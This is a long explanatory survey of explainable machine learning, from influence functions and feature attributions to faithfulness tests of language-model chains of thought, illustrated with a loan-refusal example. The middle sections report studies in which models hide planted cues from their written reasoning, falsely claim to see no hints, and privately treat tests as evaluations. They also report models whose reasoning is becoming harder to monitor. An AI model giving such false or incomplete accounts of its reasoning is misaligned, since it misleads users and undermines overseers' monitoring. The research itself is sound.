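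Suppose the lender scored the applicant by the share of ten similar borrowers who repaid. Three did, so the model's only parameter is θ = 0.3. If the error for a borrower with outcome y is ½(θ − y)², then H = 1 and ∇L = θ − y.

| Borrowers removed | Estimated score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| one who defaulted | 0.33 | 3/9 = 0.333 |
| one who repaid | 0.23 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| four who defaulted | 0.42 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

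The estimates are good for single borrowers but too low for the group of four, because each is calculated as if the other three were still included. The error matters here because, without those four borrowers, the lender would have approved the loan.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that H has an inverse. Neither usually holds for deep networks, and H has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. Koh and Liang found that their estimates matched the results of retraining almost perfectly for logistic regression and had a correlation of 0.86 with them for a small convolutional network. Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often poor for deep ones,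 and they depended on details of training.

Juhan Bae and colleagues explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that influence-function estimates for neural networks poorly match the effect of retraining from scratch without a training case z. The estimates are much closer to the effect of adjusting the trained network to rely less on z while keeping its parameters and other predictions nearly the same. They can still help a developer find mislabelled training cases, but they do not justify telling an applicant that the lender would have approved the loan if a certain borrower had never been in the data.

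### Tracing outputs to training data

Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic later applied these ideas to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of H to estimate influences, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential texts tended to share ideas with the output, not just wording. Retraining such models to check the estimates would have taken far too much computation.

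Estimates have become more accurate where there is enough computing power to retrain the model. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) calculates how a prediction depends on each training case by working back through the whole training run, instead of relying on the Hessian H. Its estimates come close to the actual effect of removing small parts of the data, provided the rest of the run stays the same. The method needs a lot of computation because it has to go back through training for each output it explains.

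OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of words of training text within seconds for passages that match a language model's output word for word. A match shows where the wording could have come from, but the model might have produced the same words without that passage.

A more recent approach is to prepare for attribution during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which links groups of generated words to parts of the input, to named concepts and to training data. Its average benchmark results are within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. To help a developer correct an output, the paper describes retrieving similar training data. Influence functions estimate how much a training text affected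 the output, but a similar text may have had little effect, because the model may have learned the same thing from thousands of others. Testing the effect of the retrieved texts directly would mean removing them and training the model again on more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

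## Explanations that a language model writes about its own answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token. Users can turn one into a classifier by describing a case in words and asking for one of a fixed set of labels. Many models can also classify photographs this way. A lender could paste the refused applicant's form into a language model and ask whether to approve the loan. The model could also write out reasons, which the lender's formula cannot do. Mumuni and Mumuni count such question-answering, along with logical rules, among the ways to make a model explainable.

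Written reasons can come about in three ways:

- *After the answer.* The model outputs "refuse", the user asks why, and the model writes a self-explanation. The answer already exists, so this text cannot have contributed to it.
- *Before the answer.* The model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and then answers. The steps become part of the input from which it produces the answer, so they can influence it. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.
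- *From a second model.* Another model receives the first one's activations, the numbers its units compute while it processes a text, and turns them into sentences.

Anyone who knows the language can read such an explanation, but nobody can follow the billions of weights behind it. This is the clearest case of comprehensible output from a model that is not interpretable, which Doran and colleagues would call a comprehensible but opaque system. The training texts contain many accounts of why banks refuse loans, so the model can plausibly cite an applicant's debt whether or not the debt affected its answer. Madsen and colleagues make the same objection to chains of thought, which may give plausible reasons unconnected to the computation. A saliency map over words is at least computed from the network's gradients, whereas the model generates a list of important words the same way it generates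 any other text.

### Planting a cue

Researchers cannot compare a written reason with billions of weights directly. Instead they change the input in a way that changes the answer, and check whether the written reasons mention the change. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to the prompt, such as worked examples in which the correct choice was always (A). On 13 reasoning tasks, the cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' explanations defended the wrong answers without mentioning the cues. Those models are long out of date, but later studies still use the design:

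1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue suggested.
4. Calculate the share of these cases in which the written reasoning mentions the cue.

Suppose a language model approves a loan application, but refuses it when the lender adds the line "A senior colleague would refuse this one". If the model's explanation for the refusal mentions only the applicant's debt, it leaves out the reason the answer changed, which must be the added line because the debt was on the form both times.

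In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test on two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 per cent of the relevant cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the cue. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained little of the variation (R² = 0.07).

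Young also scored the same cases with a second procedure, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. The table covers the five cues that consisted of text:

| Cue | Cases in which the answer changed | Cue acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Cue acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
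| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag containing an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two procedures differ by 43 percentage points on the professor cue, perhaps partly because the keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A percentage from such a study therefore means little without the exact definition of "acknowledged". DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly twice its rate in 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

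Claude Sonnet 4's ratings suggest that models mention suspicious cues more often than ordinary social ones. In a study that Young summarizes, Cornish and Rogers found a larger gap on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If this holds for other tasks, a model's written explanation is most likely to omit influences that seem ordinary, such as a colleague's opinion on a loan.

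An applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the cue. By keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are also much shorter, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences there.

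*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning records a decision to act on the cue. The study counts only cases where the model took no side without the cue, to avoid attributing to the cue a position the model would have taken anyway. According to the paper, the measure does not test whether the written reasoning produced the answer. A model might mention the professor and still have reached its answer in another way.

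### False or merely incomplete

An explanation that omits the cue may still describe other parts of the computation correctly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the planted-cue test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any explanation short enough to read has to leave out some of what influenced the network.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80 per cent of the explanations failed to mention the cue that had changed the answer. They then generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue:

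faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that followed the cue, c is the number of those that mention it, and C counts the ways of choosing k responses. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this probability was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 explanations, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra explanations made little difference when the cue was an answer key in data tags or a black square marking an answer.

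Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. The result shows that the models can mention the professor, but the increase itself is weak evidence, because even if each explanation had only a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is about 81 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁶). An applicant normally receives one explanation and, if given 16, would not know which to believe.

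An explanation may be incomplete, but that also does not excuse false statements in it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway. Such an explanation is worse than one that doesn't mention the hint, because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking for one.

### Removing the reasoning or the decisive words

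In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested chains of thought by cutting them short, inserting mistakes or replacing the text with dots. If the answer stayed the same, the model had not needed the reasoning to reach it, and they considered the reasoning post hoc. On eight benchmarks, models relied more on the reasoning as their size increased up to 13 billion parameters, and less beyond that.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether this test measures faithfulness. Once corrected for the models' preference for certain answer letters, the measure correlated strongly with accuracy on the task. A simpler problem is that the test can count an accurate explanation as unfaithful. A model that can add 17 and 25 in a single step will give the right answer without its written working, even if the working describes the same addition.

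When a model's reasoning had not mentioned the planted cue, Zaman and Srivastava replaced that reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares it changed 60 per cent. They also used causal mediation analysis to separate the cue's influence through the written reasoning from the influence that bypasses it. Some of the influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned the cue. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for the professor's answer. Those arguments would then affect the model's final answer, but a reader would not learn from them why the model argued for it.

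In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Andreas Madsen, Sarath Chandar and Siva Reddy tested explanations that a model gives after its answer. They asked a model to classify a text and name the important words, then removed those words and asked for a new classification in a separate conversation. If the label stayed the same, the words had not been necessary. For counterfactual explanations, in which the model edits the text so that it should receive the other label, they checked whether the edited text did receive that label. No type of explanation was always the most faithful. On sentiment classification, counterfactuals did best for Llama 2, while lists of important words did best for Mistral.

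Suppose a language model makes the same decisions as the lender's formula and treats anything missing from the form as absent. It refuses a loan and gives the debt as the reason. If the lender deletes the debt from the form, the model approves the loan, so the explanation passes the deletion test even though it omits the short credit history, which also mattered. If the model gives the steady income as the reason instead, the explanation fails, because the model still refuses the loan when the income is deleted. The test therefore detects some false reasons but not omitted ones. It can also reject a true reason when several reasons are each sufficient. For example, a film review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful" remains positive when only one of the words is deleted.

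### Predicting the model from its explanation

Incomplete reasons can still be useful if they help someone predict the model's other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions about cases from seven data sets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted what each model would answer for a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases were real entries that differed in at most two features. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

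NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it does not help, and negative if it makes the predictions worse.

The refused applicant has six neighbours who differ in one or two features, and the lender approves three of them. An observer who knows only about the refusal might predict refusal for all six and be right about three. Now suppose the model's explanation attributes the refusal to the debt together with the short credit history. The observer then predicts approval for anyone without that combination and is right about four, so NSG = (4/6 − 3/6) ÷ (1 − 3/6) = 0.33. The score is well below 1 even though the explanation is true, because the explanation omits that approval also requires a steady income. With that information the observer would get all six right, and the score would be 1.

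The explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Chains of thought supported the same conclusion. Some prediction errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. Even a perfect predictor would have scored only 0.78 for Qwen3-32B, whose actual score was 0.36. Average scores by subject ranged from 0.06 for moral dilemmas to 0.43 for diabetes.

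Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when the similar case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant features, and are not hiding social bias.

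Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. The researchers attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* also reports evidence from October 2025 that language models can introspect on their internal states. But across the families, the replacements provided about nine tenths of the benefit of the models' own explanations, so most of that benefit does not depend on access to the model's internals.

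Language models made all the predictions in this study, so it does not show that a loan officer would benefit as much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models before and after they saw the explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe those results as positive. They also caution that their own measure is an average, which may not be enough where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

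### Translating internal activity into text

Written reasoning is useful only as long as models put enough of their reasoning into words. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes give researchers a reason to examine a model's activations directly.

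Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to translate its activations into text and back:

1. *Verbalize.* The first copy receives an activation h, a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it.
2. *Reconstruct.* The second copy sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original numbers.
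3. *Adjust.* Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make ĥ as close to h as possible.

A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the description may still be false as a person would read it, because the two copies could be using its wording as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the training does not explicitly reward interpretable or faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when it could be inferred from the context.

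Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to look for problems. The descriptions indicated that in some tests the model represented the situation as an evaluation but did not write that it was one. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods, which matters more than how convincing the descriptions sounded. Even a correct description of an activation would show only that the model contained the information, not that the answer depended on it.

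A simpler technique, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey present a version that filters out noisy readouts and more reliably finds the intermediate results of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Madsen and colleagues build the explanation into the model, which avoids translating afterwards. Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts just before its output, and the score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from that layer. These contributions are part of the calculation, whereas a self-explanation may not be. But some of them come from a channel without named concepts, and an ordinary neural network computes how strongly each concept is present. A reader can therefore see that the concept "debt" lowered a score, but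 not how the network computed the value for "debt".

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what was happening inside a model when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey also thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. A translation of those activations into text can still be wrong, so a lender who obtained one for the refused applicant should check it by removing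 the debt from the form and running the model again.

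## Limits shared by the methods

A lender that runs several explanation methods on the same refusal will get several answers. For the applicant with a steady income, a short credit history and a debt, four of the methods give these results:

| Method | Question | Steady income | Short history | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Why does the score differ from the average? | +0.19 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
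| LIME with a narrow kernel | How much would one change alter this applicant's score? | +0.30 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Smallest counterfactuals | Which single change would bring approval? | none | a long history | no debt |
| Anchor | Which features are enough for a refusal? | not needed | needed | needed |

All four are correct for the lender's formula. Shapley values rank income first because they compare the applicant with the average of a group in which half the people have no steady income. The narrow fit ranks history first because a long history would add 0.4 to this applicant's score. Counterfactuals measure only whether a change would alter the decision, not how much it would alter the score, so debt and history tie. A lender who wanted to play down the debt could truthfully show the applicant either of the first two rows.

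*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore argues that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative only if both use the same baseline, treat absent features the same way and alter inputs in the same way. Users should first check that both methods use the same features and explain the same output, such as the score rather than the decision. In the loan example, integrated gradients and Shapley values give identical results once the baseline is 0.5 for every feature. If two methods still disagree after these checks, or if one method gives different results between runs, the user has found a real fault.

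### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all considered the raw values of different methods incomparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these criteria into six measures, including two for the top k features:

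feature agreement = (features that appear in both lists) ÷ k

rank agreement = (features in the same position in both lists) ÷ k

With k = 2, the applicant's Shapley values and narrow fit have a feature agreement of 1 because both lists contain income and history. Their rank agreement is 0 because the two features appear in opposite orders.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods and found that they often disagreed. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low. For a network that sorted news texts by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP both scored patches of pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.90.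 Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Much of the disagreement on the tabular data was between methods that measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure the effect of a small change in the input, consistently agreed with each other. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which measure a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, also consistently agreed with each other, but agreement between the two pairs was poor.

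The researchers also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. The participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Of the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

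Choosing explanations by intuition is risky because a correct explanation of a faulty model should look wrong. If a classifier labeled an image "wolf" because of the snow in it, someone who rejected that explanation as implausible would have kept the bad classifier.

*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign, though not proof, that a result does not depend on one technique. Such agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, and KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on altered inputs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that different methods give more similar explanations. This may reduce confusion for users, but agreement produced by training is no longer independent evidence.

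### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can test a method directly if they already know how the model works. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used an explainable boosting machine. This model adds up one learned curve for each feature and further terms for some pairs of features. Anyone can read off the contributions, so the overall importance of each feature is known exactly. They trained and tested such models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans to recognize who had had a heart attack, then compared the true ranking of the features with the rankings from KernelSHAP and LIME:

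| Method | Explanation samples | Kendall's τ | Pairs of features in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | any number tested | about 0.63 | 81% |

The last column can be calculated from τ if there are no ties. LIME's ten highest-ranked features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.45 with the true top ten, meaning about six were correct. TreeSHAP reached a τ of 0.884, but it explained an XGBoost model, which may itself have used the features differently.

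KernelSHAP's ranking improved with more samples, while LIME's did not, perhaps because LIME measures something else. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that a LIME coefficient is a slope, so the constant in LIME's linear model can absorb a change in the level of the output. In its experiments, which replaced exact ages with age bands, changes in the SHAP value for age correlated with changes in the output at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. LIME's values also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs, so noise may hide part of the relationship. Either way, a user who reads LIME's coefficients as a ranking of overall importance will often get the order wrong.

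### Suppressor variables

Even exact feature importances can mislead readers about the world. In Haufe and colleagues' example of a suppressor variable, X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the outcome. The best model for predicting Y is X₁ + X₂, which gives both features a weight of 1 even though X₂ alone does not help predict Y.

Suppose Y is 1 for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who default, and all variables average zero. For a borrower with Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, X₁ is −2 and the model outputs −2 + 3 = 1. The marginal Shapley values are −2 for X₁ and +3 for X₂. X₂ gets the larger value although it is unrelated to repayment, and X₁, the only informative feature, seems to count against the borrower.

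Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age.

They define a *statistical association property* that would rule out such mistakes. A method has it if every feature with a significantly non-zero score is statistically associated with the target:

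xⱼ has non-zero importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

According to their summary of earlier work, these methods lack the property:

- gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation;
- LIME, Shapley values and both the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP (for Shapley values, the result may depend on how the user defines v);
- permutation importance and partial dependence plots;
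- counterfactual explanations.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores in a two-feature problem and shows that several methods cannot give the suppressor a score of zero when the features are correlated. In the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Anchors also gave suppressors nonzero scores. A common test of faithfulness, which deletes the highest-scoring features and measures how much worse the model becomes, has the same weakness. Deleting the suppressor makes the prediction much worse, so a method that highlights it passes the test.

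Simple linear models do not avoid the problem, because the misleading numbers are their own weights. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, X₁ is the outcome plus noise, and X₂ is only noise that has a correlation c with the noise in X₁. The best linear model has

weight of X₂ ÷ weight of X₁ = −c × s₁ ÷ s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noise terms. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is twice s₂, X₂ has 1.6 times the weight of the only informative feature, with the opposite sign. Additive models such as the explainable boosting machine can mislead in the same way. A sparse model leaves fewer features to check, but any of them may still be a suppressor.

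One reply is that an attribution describes the model, not the world. The model adds X₂, so changing X₂ changes its output, and a score of zero would be unfaithful to the model. The 2021 simulation paper also acknowledges that a suppressor depends on the target once the other features are known. Someone who knows that X₁ is −2 can work out Y by learning X₂, so X₂ is worth collecting.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, but they argue that users need to know more. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the attribution score doesn't show whether the model uses sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from another feature. A faithful attribution therefore shows that the model uses a feature X₂, but not that X₂ is related to the outcome. How often this difference matters is uncertain. According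 to the 2021 paper, the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

Haufe had already proposed a remedy for linear models, called Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the first example, X₂ gets zero because it is unrelated to Y, which the model reproduces exactly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this to single predictions with a method called PatternLocal:

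1. *Fit a local linear model* with LIME, KernelSHAP or gradients.
2. *Apply it to real training cases*, and give more weight to those that resemble the case being explained.
3. *Score each feature* by how well the local model's output predicts it among those cases.

Researchers tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which a shape determined the class, so they knew which pixels were relevant. It consistently did better than the other methods. But it needs enough training cases near the one being explained. The researchers also tuned every method on separate artificial images, and such tuning is hard with real data because nobody knows the correct explanation.

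Covariance can also have the opposite effect and give importance to a feature the model does not use. If a steady income and a company pension always go together, they have the same covariance with the lender's score, so Pattern would give the unused pension as much importance as income. Marginal Shapley values, which give the pension zero importance, would be more useful to an applicant who wanted to contest how the lender reached its decision.

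### What attributions cannot guarantee

People often use attributions to predict how a model will respond to a change in its input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that no complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can guarantee a correct prediction. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over the baseline cases. It is linear, in their sense, if each feature in a purely additive model gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole model.

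The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Some baseline cases have values of the feature outside the range of interest around the case.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, which can behave in any way within that range and follow connected straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near a case, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Then, for any rule based only on the attribution,

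specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second hypothesis is true. Both are worst-case values over the models in the class. No rule has a better guarantee than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

Two models that use only the amount of debt show how this can happen. The applicant owes $5,000, and the baseline consists of one person with no debt and one who owes $10,000.

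| Debt | $0 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Score in model B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In both models the applicant's score is 0.3 and the baseline average is 0.4, so any complete method gives debt a value of −0.10. But paying off $1,000 raises the score to 0.4 in model A and lowers it to 0.2 in model B. The proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes the model elsewhere until the attribution has the desired value. A lender could exclude model B by guaranteeing that more debt never raises a score, but the applicant would then know the direction of the effect without any attribution.

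A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions fail in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it, for changes of up to 10 per cent of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The tests used small changes, which favours methods that look only at nearby inputs, but they are still fair tests of how people use attributions. For example, the paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

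Local surrogates have a related limit. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as great as the largest error the best simple model makes across all inputs. For example, the narrow fit for the refused applicant is exact for six kinds of applicant but wrong by 0.3 for the other two, while the best linear model for all eight is never wrong by more than 0.075.

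The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues leaves several possibilities open. Attributions describe linear models correctly, and gradients work for sufficiently small changes. A user who can query the model can also try the change. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

where n is the number of queries, and they never report an effect that does not exist. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent for one feature. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 queries.

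Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the question to anchors and counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other cases. The lender's three yes-or-no features have eight possible combinations, which allow 2⁸ = 256 sets of decisions. An applicant who knows only that they were refused is left with 128. If the lender adds that it would have approved them without the debt, 64 remain, so this counterfactual is informative. But if debt can be any amount, an applicant who learns the decision for one other exact amount can infer nothing certain about the rest, unless they also know that the model's output changes slowly.

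Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any size. The explanations become informative when the possible models are simple enough, for example trees of limited depth. A lender could make an explanation more useful by also guaranteeing a limit on how fast its score can change or how deep its tree is.

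### Models that are interpretable from the start

If explanations are reliable only for simple models, a lender could use a simple model that needs no separate explanation. This is Rudin's position for high-stakes decisions, since an explanation that matched a black box completely could simply replace it. Rudin also argues that suitable models are likely to exist. For many data sets there is a large *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best one:

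Rashomon set = {M : error(M) ≤ error(best model) + ε}

The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that if this set is large, it often contains a model that people can understand.

Evidence from tables supports this. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten kinds of model on the heart-attack data, after removing two features that largely reveal an existing diagnosis. The table shows the AUROC of five of them, where 0.5 would be guessing:

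| Model | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | linear | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive, with some pairs | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | many trees | 0.8430 |
| Neural network | layers of weighted sums | 0.8432 |
| TabICL | large pretrained model for tables | 0.8440 |

The explainable boosting machine's result differed from the best model's by 0.001. It scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. Removing the two features lowered every model's result by about 0.05, so the choice of data mattered much more than the choice of model. These results come from one survey, and black boxes may still help with other tables.

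In the same study, the explainable boosting machine with a single threshold detected 89 per cent of men's heart attacks but only 75 per cent of women's. The researchers could see in the model how sex interacted with age, general health and smoking. By editing these terms and adjusting the thresholds, they reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. In XGBoost, separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap almost as much, to 1.1 points. The glass-box model made it easier to inspect the cause and document the repair, but it was not necessary for the repair.

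There is less evidence on images, and it is less favourable. Gjølbye and colleagues write that self-explaining models, such as networks that compare images with prototypes, often perform worse than conventional ones and usually have to be retrained completely. They mention this as background and did not test it.

For language models, the best evidence in 2026 on how interpretability affects performance comes from Madsen and colleagues. Their Steerling-8B performed nearly as well as models trained with more computing power, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of its concept layer. In a more useful experiment, they trained two kinds of language model with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale, and the larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. These results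 count against the view that interpretability must reduce performance more as models improve. But the developers chose the measures of interpretability, and the network below the concept layer remains opaque.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's criticisms of post hoc methods but argues that a decision tree cannot replace a language model. He proposes using the language model only to read documents and write up results, while a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, does the reasoning. At the lender, the language model might extract income, history and debt from an applicant's letter, and the network would assess the loan. The applicant could then challenge a particular probability in the network. Leonelli describes the translation from text to variables as unsolved, and an applicant whose letter the language model misread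 would still be harmed by a black box.

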